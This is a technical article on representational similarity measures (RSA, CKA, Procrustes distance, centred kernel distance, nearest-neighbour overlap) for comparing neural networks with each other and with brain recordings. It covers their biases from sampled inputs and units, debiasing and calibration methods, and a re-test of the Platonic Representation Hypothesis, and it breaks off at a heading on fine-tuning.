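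A high score can also mislead researchers who use it as evidence that a model resembles a brain. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted artificial data to maximise its similarity to recorded neural activity. The data could score highly without encoding the variables of the animal's task in the way the neurons did, especially with CKA. The optimisation captured the largest component of the recordings first, and it captured the smaller ones earlier with Procrustes distance than with CKA.

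For example, suppose the recordings have four components that account for 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the variance, and only the third encodes the animal's choice. The artificial data reproduce the components one at a time, starting with the largest.

| Components reproduced | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity s |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.926 | 0.775 |
| First two | 0.976 | 0.894 |
| First three, including the choice | 0.988 | 0.949 |
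| All four | 1 | 1 |

Data that contain no information about the choice can reach a CKA of 0.976. Adding the choice raises CKA by 0.012 and Procrustes similarity by 0.055. Procrustes distance is therefore more informative here, but a similarity of 0.894 could still mislead someone who treats anything near 0.9 as a close match. Testing directly whether the choice can be decoded would show whether that information is present.

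### Inputs with confounded features

The choice of inputs can make two networks look identical even if they respond to different things. Suppose one network represents only an object's shape, as 0 for round and 1 for square, and another represents only its colour, as 0 for red and 1 for blue. If every round object in the set is red and every square one is blue, the two networks have the same RDM, and all the measures give a perfect score.

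Now suppose the set contains one object of each kind: round and red, round and blue, square and red, and square and blue. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity both fall to 0, although the networks have not changed. Spearman's rho is −0.5, because two objects with the same shape always differ in colour, and two with the same colour always differ in shape. Partial confounding gives intermediate scores. With 90 objects split evenly between the two usual combinations and ten split evenly between the two unusual ones, linear CKA is 0.64 and Procrustes similarity is 0.80.

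Natural photographs contain many such correlations. Animals and vehicles differ in shape, texture, colour and background, so a network that relies on texture and a brain that relies on shape could produce similar RDMs. Adding more photographs of the same kind wouldn't break the correlation. The researcher needs inputs that separate the features, such as an image that combines an animal's shape with a vehicle's texture.

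Similarities already present in the inputs can also raise the score between networks that have learned different things. Davari and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and one left untrained. Its early layers had fairly high CKA with those of the other two. But the three networks' filters looked very different, and their features were not equally useful when tested with linear probes. A plausible explanation is that early layers, even random ones, preserve much of the similarity between the input images.

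One remedy is to compute an RDM from the raw inputs, use regression to remove its contribution from each network's RDM, and compare what remains. This helps only with similarities that the input RDM captures, and pixel distances, for example, may not capture shared texture or background. An untrained network of the same design is also a useful baseline, because it shows how high the score can be without learning.

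The choice of images matters even more for Gaussian CKA with a small bandwidth, because details specific to individual images have more influence on local similarity (*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*).

### The same function with different geometry

Two networks can compute the same outputs from very different hidden representations, as the example with XA and A⁻¹W showed. In 2025 Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe analysed this mathematically in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step between them. The outputs of such a network depend only on the product of its weight matrices, and many different sets of matrices have the same product.

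An example in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows how far the geometry can diverge. It describes pairs of representations that an invertible linear map turns into each other, and whose next layers produce identical outputs, but whose linear CKA is

2M / (M² + 1),

which approaches 0 as M grows. We can build such a pair from two features, such as animal or vehicle and small or large, each coded as −1 or 1. In the first network, M units copy the first feature and one unit carries the second. In the other network, one unit carries the first feature and M units copy the second. The next layer can average the copies in each case and recover the same two numbers. With four inputs, one for each combination of the features, the scores are:

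| M | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity s | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.198 | 0.5 |

Rho stays at 0.5 for every M above 1, because the inputs that differ in both features are always the furthest apart. CKA and Procrustes similarity keep falling as M grows, because the feature with more copies takes up a growing share of the variance.

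*Contravariance Theory* proposes converting the similarity matrices to a standard form before computing CKA. One version weights each essential class of units equally, whatever its scale, and another weights each class by its role in the computation. Networks that are exactly equivalent in this sense then have a CKA of 1. The conversion deliberately discards the relative size of the features, so the corrected score measures something different from ordinary CKA.

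### Adding noise that the task doesn't use

A network can also contain an exact copy of another network's representation and still have a similarity score close to zero. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found this problem while looking for a way to train networks to solve the same task differently. A network penalised for similarity to an existing one could avoid the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding irrelevant activity.

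In one analysis, the first network's activity lies in k dimensions, and the second network has the same k dimensions, rotated, plus independent noise in many others. When the noise is very strong and has many more dimensions than there are inputs, the second network's kernel matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, which contains no information about the task. Linear CKA between the networks is then at most about √(k/n) for n inputs. With four task dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this bound is 0.02.

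The noise must be strong to have this effect, and moderate noise affects the measures differently. Suppose each network has 128 units, as in their experiments, and the second uses four dimensions for the task and 124 for noise. If the four task dimensions have equal variance and there are many inputs, the scores are approximately:

| Noise variance relative to task variance | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity s |
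|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 10 times | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 100 times | 0.06 | 0.10 |

When the two variances are equal, the noise is spread over so many weak dimensions that it hardly affects CKA, but Procrustes similarity falls immediately.

The effect on RSA depends on how researchers compare the RDMs. As the noise grows, it increasingly determines the order of the distances, so Spearman's rho approaches zero. Qian and Pehlevan instead use the uncentred cosine between squared distances. They state that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but their formula reduces to the mean of the first network's squared distances divided by their root mean square, which does not shrink as inputs are added. For four independent, normally distributed dimensions, this ratio is about 0.82, so this version of RSA gives a misleadingly high score instead of a low one.

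Linear regression can reveal the hidden copy if it predicts the clean network from the noisy one, which gives a perfect score. Predicting in the other direction gives a score near zero. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised the first kind of prediction. They note that canonical correlation analysis would also work.

With this penalty, they found recurrent networks that solved three standard tasks in unusual ways. For each task, they had also trained 40 ordinary networks, using ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. These ordinary networks were highly predictable from one another. When the task was to remember an angle, the ordinary networks stored it as a stable position on a ring, while the first alternative network used activity that rotated over time. The alternatives usually did worse under the training conditions, but some did better under difficult ones. For example,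 the network with rotating activity did clearly better when the noise was high and the angle had to be remembered for most of the trial.

Separately trained networks may therefore be highly similar because the training method favors certain solutions, even if the task has others. The ordinary and alternative networks had both learned the task, but their differences in difficult conditions show that they were not functionally equivalent.

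### The same geometry with different units

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance can give high scores to networks whose individual units behave very differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this using an 800-unit layer in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In some networks, an extra term in the training objective made units that preferred the same digit respond more alike. These units came to specialise in one digit, while units in the baseline networks tended to respond to several.

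To detect the change, Bertram and colleagues compare units instead of inputs. They place each unit at a point that reflects its responses to all the stimuli, so that units with similar responses lie close together. They then use the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one cloud of points can match those within another, without a known pairing between the points. Averages over 20 random seeds, with scores relative to the baseline networks, were:

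| Measure | Baseline networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, with Spearman's rho | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The differences in the first three rows were not significant. These measures are insensitive to the change because they ignore rotations, which researchers normally want. A rotation can turn a layer where each unit responds to one digit into one where every unit responds to several, without changing any distance between the representations of inputs. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, could detect such a change.

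The two groups also differed in their weights and in how individual units contributed to the outputs. In the second convolutional layer, units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected in the clustered networks (scoring 0.501 on a measure of this, against 0.277 in the baseline). The evidence for a difference in behaviour is weaker. The clustered networks averaged 28.2% accuracy on heavily blurred digits, against 31.8% for the baseline. This difference was significant overall but not at any single level of blur.

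Strengthening the extra term eventually affected the geometry too. In a separate series of networks, the strongest setting reduced RSA to 0.897, CKA to 0.936 and Gromov-Wasserstein similarity to 0.284. So changing the units can also lower scores on the older measures. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term changed several properties at once, and that nobody has yet checked their measure against known differences between circuits in models and brains.

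The pattern was similar for two selections of about 100 neurons each from recordings of mouse retina, one spread across all response types and the other concentrated in ten clusters. Compared with the full population, RSA was 0.89 for the spread-out selection and 0.95 for the clustered one, and CKA was 0.97 and 0.98 respectively. But in a network trained to predict the activity of mouse visual cortex, clustering the selection reduced RSA from 0.88 to 0.75 and CKA from 0.94 to 0.85. Both scores are often insensitive to clustering, but they can fall when the clustered units also fail to preserve the distances between inputs.

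### Which faults a different measure can fix

No measure based on pairwise geometry can distinguish two networks that have the same centred kernel matrix. Switching from RSA to CKA or Procrustes distance therefore can't separate a shape network from a colour network when the inputs confound shape with colour; that requires different inputs. Nor can it distinguish specialist units from a rotated version of them, which requires a measure that compares units.

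Conversely, networks with identical outputs can have representations with different geometry, so any measure that responds to changes in relative distance will sometimes give them a low score. A measure that ignored all invertible linear maps would avoid this, but it couldn't detect any differences between layers with as many units as inputs. Comparing the outputs directly is a better way to find out whether two networks compute the same function.

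Linear CKA is especially sensitive to a few inputs or large components, and Procrustes distance is less so. Spearman's rho limits the influence of any one input, but it can miss a large movement, as with network B. Researchers can check for undue influence by removing the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing the score.

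## How many inputs and units does a trustworthy score need?

A small sample can make a score misleading even when no input is unusual. Two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 1,000 rows (inputs) and 4,096 columns (units), have a linear CKA of about 0.80. With 100 rows, it is 0.98. A researcher who got 0.80 for two real layers with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units each could not tell from that score alone whether the networks were related.

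### Why unrelated representations score high

Let X and Y each hold n × p independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A diagonal entry of K = XXᵀ is the dot product of an input's row with itself. This is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. An entry off the diagonal is the dot product of two unrelated rows, which is zero on average and has a variance of p. The squared entries of K therefore add up to about np² on the diagonal and n²p off it, or np(n + p) in total, and the same holds for L = YYᵀ. When we multiply the matching entries of K and L, the off-diagonal products cancel on average and the diagonal ones add up to about np². Dividing gives

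CKA ≈ np² / (np(n + p)) = p/(n + p).

Double centring changes these sums slightly, but the ratio of their expected values is exactly p/(n + p). For unrelated layers of different sizes, the formula gives:

| Units | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 290,400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

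The last row is the width of the flattened first layer in the networks of Li and colleagues.

All of this similarity comes from the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself and are positive in every network. Gaussian CKA with a very small bandwidth, described earlier, is an extreme case of the same problem.

Real layers usually have a lower baseline than the table suggests, because their units are correlated and differ in variance. For n inputs, the same calculation then gives a baseline of D/(n + D), where D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy. If a 4,096-unit layer has a participation ratio of 50, its baseline with 1,000 inputs is 0.05 instead of 0.80. To keep the baseline below 0.05, a researcher needs about 19 times as many inputs as the participation ratio.

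Correlating two RDMs avoids this inflation. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and in the random example every remaining squared distance is about 2p. Pearson correlation and Spearman's rho ignore that common level and compare only how the distances vary around it. This variation is unrelated in the two networks, so the correlation averages zero. Cosine similarity between the same RDMs keeps the common level, so it is about p/(p + 2), or 0.9995 for 4,096 units, regardless of the number of inputs.

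Procrustes similarity is also inflated, and the inflation shrinks more slowly than linear CKA's as the number of inputs grows. For unrelated random representations with many more inputs (n) than units (p), Procrustes similarity is about 0.85√(p/n). Two unrelated 512-unit layers would therefore have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.19 with 10,000 inputs, compared with a linear CKA of 0.05.

### Correcting for the sampled inputs

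Setting the diagonal of each kernel matrix to zero is not quite enough, because centring also uses each input more than once. The HSIC of a whole population of inputs is an average over four inputs drawn at random. If k₁₂ is the similarity of the first two in one network and l₁₂ is their similarity in the other, the quantity to average is

k₁₂l₁₂ + k₁₂l₃₄ − 2k₁₂l₁₃.

The plug-in estimate includes cases where the same input fills two of the four places, and these coincidences produce the inflation. In 2012 Le Song and colleagues published an estimator that averages only over sets of four different inputs:

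HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Here K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred kernel matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The first term multiplies the two matrices' similarities for each pair of different inputs, and the other two terms do the centring. Using this estimator for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which averages about zero for unrelated representations and can be negative.

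Debiased CKA doesn't need more inputs than units. For unrelated representations, its standard deviation with n inputs is about √2/n, however many units they have. With 100 inputs it therefore gives 0 ± 0.014, while the plug-in score for 4,096 random units is 0.98. The standard deviation is larger when the representations are related. For two normally distributed units with a true CKA of 0.5, it is about 0.07 with 100 inputs, 0.02 with 1,000 and 0.007 with 10,000. A hundred inputs are therefore enough to show that two such units are related, but not to distinguish a CKA of 0.50 from 0.55.

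The correction changes which network scores as closer to A. Plug-in linear CKA was 0.923 for A and B and 0.932 for A and C, but the debiased values are 0.997 and 0.910. This is weak evidence that B is closer, because the estimator needs at least four inputs and has almost nothing to average with only four. The correction also assumes that the inputs are a sample from a larger population. If a researcher cares only about these four inputs, there is no sampling bias to remove and the plug-in value is the right one.

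In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed how much the correction can matter. They compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. The recordings were fMRI responses to 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854, with three people in each dataset. For each comparison, they also computed the score with the brain responses shuffled across images and with random numbers in place of the brain data.

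Plug-in CKA was high even for random numbers. With the real recordings, it rose from layer to layer in both networks, and it rose in the same way after shuffling, so the rise alone is not evidence about the visual system. The correctly ordered fMRI data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled data, and the MEG data scored no higher. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for correctly ordered fMRI data and about zero for correctly ordered MEG data.

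Differences in width can produce such a trend by themselves. For unrelated random representations with p₁ and p₂ units, the plug-in score is about

√(p₁p₂ / ((n + p₁)(n + p₂))).

With 720 images, a brain region of 500 voxels would score 0.41 against an unrelated layer of 512 units and 0.63 against one of 25,088. A researcher looking for the layer that best matches the region would pick the wider one only because of its width.

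Kornblith and colleagues had recommended the debiased version in an update to their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues found that later publications still used the plug-in score. The near-zero result for MEG comes from 39 sensors averaged over a 50-millisecond window. Noisy or sparse recordings can hide a real relation, so this result doesn't prove that the networks and the brain have nothing in common.

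### Correcting for the sampled units

An electrode array records a few hundred neurons out of many millions, and sampling so few units usually makes debiased CKA too low. The numerator of CKA compares units from two different systems, while the denominator compares each system with itself. In the denominator, each unit is therefore also paired with itself, and these perfect matches make the denominator too large.

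Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculated the size of the effect. If the two populations have participation ratios D₁ and D₂ and the researcher samples p₁ and p₂ units, the debiased score is on average about the true CKA divided by

√((1 + (D₁ − 1)/p₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/p₂)).

The formula assumes that the units have equal variance and that the HSIC estimates vary little. One simulation compared two samples of 200 units from populations with the same 300-dimensional geometry. The true CKA was 1, but the formula gives 0.40. To keep the score within 10% of the true value, each sample would need about nine units per dimension, or roughly 2,700 here. If one system is a network whose units are all available, only the other system's factor applies, and that system needs about four units per dimension.

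Their remedy leaves out the pairs in which a unit meets itself, just as the estimator by Song and colleagues leaves out repeated inputs. In the simulations, this recovered a CKA close to 1 even with few units. A small bias remains because CKA divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others. Averaging the HSIC values over several independent experiments before dividing reduces this bias.

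Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, use principal components to explain why sampling fewer units lowers CKA. When a researcher samples only some of the units, a component with large enough variance keeps roughly its true pattern across inputs. If its variance is below a threshold that depends on the ratio of inputs to units, its estimated pattern mixes with those of other components until it is nearly random. Kang and colleagues tested this on random projections of ResNet18 activations for CIFAR-10 images. As the number of sampled units fell, fewer components kept their patterns, and the CKA between the layer and a sample of its units also fell.

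They also estimate what the full population would show. They assume that the variances of the components follow a power law, fit that law to the sample, and work backwards to the patterns the two systems share. This gives more detail than the single number from Chun and colleagues, but it depends on the power-law assumption and can recover only the largest components. Since centred RSA is equivalent to CKA, the analysis applies to both.

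Sampling inputs and sampling units can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. The matrices of random numbers from the start of this section had a plug-in score of 0.80. If the 4,096 units are the whole layer and the 1,000 inputs are a sample, the true CKA is 0 and the score is far too high. The 1,000 inputs could instead be all that matter, with the units sampled from two huge populations in which every input is equally unlike every other. Both populations would then have the same geometry, so the true CKA would be 1 and the score would be too low. The matrices alone are not enough to tell which description is right. A researcher comparing two trained networks can usually read every unit, so the sampling of inputs is the main concern.

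### A distance with an unbiased estimate

*Centered Kernel Distance* avoids the ratio that keeps CKA slightly biased even after both corrections. The distance it analyses, CKD, is defined by

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L),

where each kernel matrix is first divided by its number of units. This is the squared distance between the two centred kernels. It keeps the scale of the activations, so with the plug-in HSIC values, CKD is 79.9 between networks A and B but only 3.5 between A and C, mostly because B is so spread out.

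CKD² only adds and subtracts HSIC values, so unbiased estimates of those values give an unbiased estimate of CKD². *Centered Kernel Distance* uses the estimator by Song and colleagues for the last term. For the other two, it uses the version by Chun and colleagues, which also leaves out repeated units.

No such estimator exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance, and a simple example proves it. In one system, every unit responds to the inputs with pattern a. In the other, each unit follows pattern a with probability t and an unrelated pattern b otherwise. For the two full populations, the measures are:

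| Measure | True value |
|---|---|
| CKA | t / √(t² + (1 − t)²) |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 2 − 2√t |
| CKD² | 2(1 − t)² |

A researcher who samples units from the second system learns about t only from the number that follow pattern a. That number has a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimator over all possible samples is a polynomial in t. CKA and squared Procrustes distance are not polynomials in t, so no estimator of either can be right on average for every t. CKD² is a polynomial, and two units are enough to estimate it without bias. The estimate is 2 if both units follow pattern b and 0 otherwise, which averages to 2(1 − t)², the value of CKD². Even without an unbiased estimator, the bias can still be small, and Chun and colleagues found that little remained after their correction.

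The variance of the CKD² estimate has a simple bound. For n inputs and samples of p₁ and p₂ units, let ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂. The variance is then at most

C · (CKD² · ε + ε²).

The constant C depends on how extreme the units' responses can be, but not on the dimension of the inputs. Estimating CKD therefore needn't take more data for photographs than for simple patterns. By contrast, the data needed to estimate a single unit's response to every possible input grow exponentially with the dimension. The first term shrinks when the systems are similar, so small distances are easier to estimate. The proof gives only a very loose value for C, so the bound shows how fast the error falls but can't provide error bars.

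Because ε is the sum of a term for inputs and a term for units, the scarcer of the two limits accuracy. With 1,000 inputs and 100 units per system, ε is 0.021. Increasing the inputs to 100,000 reduces it only to 0.020, while keeping 1,000 inputs and increasing the units to 1,000 reduces it to 0.003. *Centered Kernel Distance* therefore recommends recording about as many units as inputs, if both are equally easy to add. Its results on random networks, trained image networks and recordings from two macaques followed the predicted pattern, whereas the variance of CKA was much less regular.

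The same bound holds, with a different constant, for the distance between double-centred RDMs of squared Euclidean distances. In brain data, noise that is independent across neurons does not bias the estimate, but noise that neurons share does. Removing that bias requires showing each stimulus twice and multiplying only responses from different presentations.

### Testing whether a score could be chance

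Distances that share an input are related, but a standard significance test for a correlation would treat the 1,225 distances among 50 inputs as independent observations. The threshold for significance would then be a correlation of about 0.06. In the extreme case, every distance is the sum of two numbers, one for each input, that measure how unusual those inputs are. The Pearson correlation between two such RDMs equals the correlation between the two lists of 50 numbers, which has to reach about 0.28 to be significant.

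A permutation test accounts for this dependence. The researcher shuffles the input labels in one network, which moves whole rows and columns of its matrix together, and recomputes the score. Shuffling individual entries instead would destroy the dependence and make the test far too lenient. Repeating the label shuffle several thousand times shows what scores arise when the inputs of the two networks don't correspond. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. The number of inputs limits how low the p-value can be. Four inputs have only 24 possible orders, so no result for networks A, B and C can have a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.042.

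The test works for any of the measures, including plug-in scores, because the shuffled scores are inflated too. For linear CKA, the average over all shuffles has an exact formula:

√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the two sampled representations. With participation ratios of 30 and 50 and 200 images, shuffled data average 0.19, so a plug-in CKA of 0.25 would be unimpressive. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses shuffled baselines to recheck claims that models are converging.

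Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. Neighbouring frames of a film resemble each other in any network, so a researcher should shuffle long stretches of film instead of single frames. A significant result shows only that the score depends on how the inputs are matched across the two networks. Even two untrained networks would pass the test if they preserved some of the pixel similarity between inputs.

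### Error bars and noise ceilings

A researcher can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a score would change with other inputs. The researcher draws n inputs from the original n with replacement, computes the score, and repeats this many times. The spread of the scores estimates the uncertainty. Some inputs appear more than once in a resample, and the distance between copies is zero in both networks, so RSA must leave those pairs out. When comparing two models with the same brain or network, the researcher should use the same resamples for both models and look at the difference in their scores.

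Schütt and colleagues wanted conclusions that hold for both new people and new stimuli. They found that resampling both at once counts the variance from measurement noise three times. Their correction runs three bootstraps, one over people, one over stimuli and one over both, and combines the variances so that the noise counts once. Suppose that differences between people contribute a variance of 4, differences between stimuli 3 and noise 1. The bootstrap over people gives 5, the one over stimuli 4 and the one over both 10, so the corrected variance is 2 × 5 + 2 × 4 − 10 = 8, which is the correct total. For trained networks, random seeds can replace people if the conclusion should hold for new training runs.

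When the units are a sample, *Centered Kernel Distance* recommends resampling inputs and units together. This fails if the true distance is close to zero, so testing whether two systems have the same geometry needs another method, such as a permutation test that shuffles units between the systems. Shuffling input labels instead tests whether the systems are related at all.

Even a perfect model of the brain can't reach a correlation of 1 with noisy data from people who differ from one another. The noise ceiling estimates the highest correlation such a model could reach. Schütt and colleagues compute an upper bound from the RDM that fits all the subjects best, which for Pearson correlation is the average of their standardised RDMs. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes each subject's own noise. For the lower bound, they find the best RDM for some of the subjects and test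 it on the others.

For example, suppose everyone shares one true geometry and their RDMs differ only by independent noise. If any two people's RDMs correlate at 0.25, the RDM of a model with exactly that geometry would correlate at 0.50 with each person's.

| Number of people | Lower bound | Perfect model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A model that scores 0.45 is close to the best possible result here, although 0.45 looks mediocre. With five people, the score is above the lower bound of the noise ceiling, so we can't rule out that the model is perfect. This may be due more to the amount of data than to the quality of the model. When two trained networks are compared without noise, the ceiling is 1, but the similarity between training runs of the same design is a useful reference point.

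### What the computation costs

Using more inputs reduces both bias and error, but a table of all pairs grows with the square of n. In double precision, one kernel matrix or RDM takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 inputs and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. For two layers of p units each, the approximate costs are:

| Measure | Time grows as | Memory grows as |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Spearman's rho | n²p + n² log n | n² |
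| Gaussian CKA | n²p | n² |
| Linear CKA from kernel matrices | n²p | n² |
| Linear CKA from YᵀX | np² | p² |
| Procrustes distance from XᵀY | np² + p³ | p² |

The memory column leaves out the activations. Linear CKA can be computed from YᵀX or from kernel matrices, and the better choice depends on whether there are more inputs or more units. A flattened layer of 290,400 units would need a matrix YᵀX with 84 billion entries, while the kernel matrix for 10,000 images has 100 million.

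Removing the bias takes little extra computation. With the linear kernel, all three terms of the estimator by Song and colleagues can be computed from YᵀX, the row norms and the column sums, without building the kernel matrix. The correction for sampled units adds time proportional to np. A permutation test takes longer because each shuffle requires a new score.

When n and p are both large, or the kernel is Gaussian, a researcher can estimate CKA from minibatches, which are small random groups of inputs, as Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith did in their study of wide and deep networks. The method computes the three HSIC values in each batch, averages each of them over the batches, and then forms the ratio. It must use the corrected estimator, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that every batch shares. With batches of 256 inputs, two unrelated random layers of 4,096 units would have a plug-in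 CKA of 0.94 however many batches the researcher averaged.

Minibatches save memory by leaving out most pairs. If 10,000 inputs form batches of 256, only about 2.6% of all pairs fall within the same batch, so the estimate is noisier than one from the full matrix. Reshuffling the inputs into new batches several times brings in more pairs. With a Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth should stay the same in every batch, since otherwise each batch measures something slightly different. Spearman's rho can't be computed batch by batch because each rank depends on all the other distances, but a researcher can estimate it from a random sample of pairs. Procrustes distance doesn't need such an approximation, since XᵀY is a sum over inputs and can be computed exactly by adding up the batches.

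## What have these measures shown about current models?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. Their evidence was that similarity scores rose with the capability of the models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 re-test, finds that much of this rise comes from the size of the networks. The remaining finding is that the networks agree about which inputs lie near each other.

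Vision models and text-only language models can't take the same input, so researchers compare them using images paired with texts. The vision model receives the image, the language model receives the text, and row i of each model's matrix holds its activations for pair i. The re-test follows the procedure of Huh and colleagues, with 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, 17 vision models, and 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each of the 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, it compares every layer of one with every layer of the other and keeps the highest score.

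### Comparing neighbours

Some of the scores came from measures that consider only each input's nearest neighbours. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to input i in each network, written N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share that appears in both sets:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is closely related to the Jaccard similarity that did well in *ReSi*. With k = 1, every input has the same nearest neighbour in networks A and B, so their overlap is 1. In C, input 3 is closest to input 1 instead of input 2, so the overlap between A and C is 0.75. Like Spearman's rho, this measure puts B closer than C to A, because moving input 4 further out in B doesn't change which input is nearest to it.

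Unrelated networks share neighbours only by chance. With n inputs, the expected fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other is k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01, however wide the layers are.

CKA with neighbourhood alignment (CKNNA) combines this idea with kernel matrices. Let M_X be a matrix with a 1 wherever input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i in X, and 0 elsewhere. M_Y does the same for Y, and M has a 1 only where both do. If ∘ multiplies matching entries and ⟨·,·⟩ adds up the products of matching entries, then

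CKNNA = ⟨H(M∘K)H, H(M∘L)H⟩ / (‖H(M_X∘K)H‖ · ‖H(M_Y∘L)H‖).

The numerator uses only pairs that are neighbours in both networks, while each factor in the denominator uses all the neighbours in one network. The score therefore tends to fall when the networks share fewer neighbours.

### How size raises the score

Linear CKA rises with layer width for related layers, as it does for the unrelated layers in the previous section. Suppose two layers of equal width share half the variance of every unit, which gives a true CKA of 0.25. With 1,024 inputs, the plug-in score is about 0.63 if the layers have 1,024 units and 0.92 if they have 8,192, the greatest width in the re-test. A researcher who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that the wider models were more alike.

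Depth raises the reported similarity between two models because researchers report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the scores aren't independent and the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

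*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects with the kind of permutation test described in the previous section, using a few hundred shuffles. From the shuffled scores and the original, it takes a threshold τ that no more than 5% of them exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated version of a score s is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

A score at or below the threshold τ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, shuffled data would average about 0.50 at 1,024 units and 0.89 at 8,192. Using these averages as τ gives a calibrated score of 0.25 at both widths. The actual threshold is a little above the average, so the calibrated score is slightly below 0.25.

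If the reported score is the highest over all layer pairs, the calibration has to repeat that search. The researcher applies each shuffle to every layer of one model, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs and keeps the highest. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum isn't enough. In simulations with unrelated models, scores calibrated this way still rose with the number of layers.

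### What remains of the convergence

The next table shows how strongly each measure's score correlates with the capability ranking of the language models, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
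| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Calibration removes much of the trend for vision and language models to become more similar as they improve when similarity is measured by overall arrangement, but almost none of it when similarity is measured by neighbours. All 204 combinations scored significantly above chance with both kinds of measure, so vision and language models do share some global structure. The evidence that they share more of it as they improve is weaker after calibration, though correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 leave room for some global convergence. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 combinations.

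The re-test of convergence doesn't cover RSA. In the simulations with unrelated data, RSA with Spearman's rho stayed near zero at every width, so its scores probably need correcting mainly for the choice of layers. It is still unknown whether rho rises with capability after that correction.

Based on these results, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhood relationships. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true. The same pattern appeared with videos instead of images. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, while neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability, though only for the two largest video encoders.

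The paper also argues that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. Its evidence is that Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1 gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near 0. This evidence is weak because, if the bandwidth is a tenth of the typical distance between inputs, the kernel matrices are almost the identity, as with the very small bandwidths described earlier. We would then expect a chance-level score whether or not the models agree. At larger bandwidths, Gaussian CKA scores did show significant alignment, although the rise with capability flattened.

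The language models in this test date from 2022 and 2023, and today's leading models are far more capable. Repeating the test on them requires access to their activations, which companies generally don't provide for closed models.

### Before and after fine-tuning

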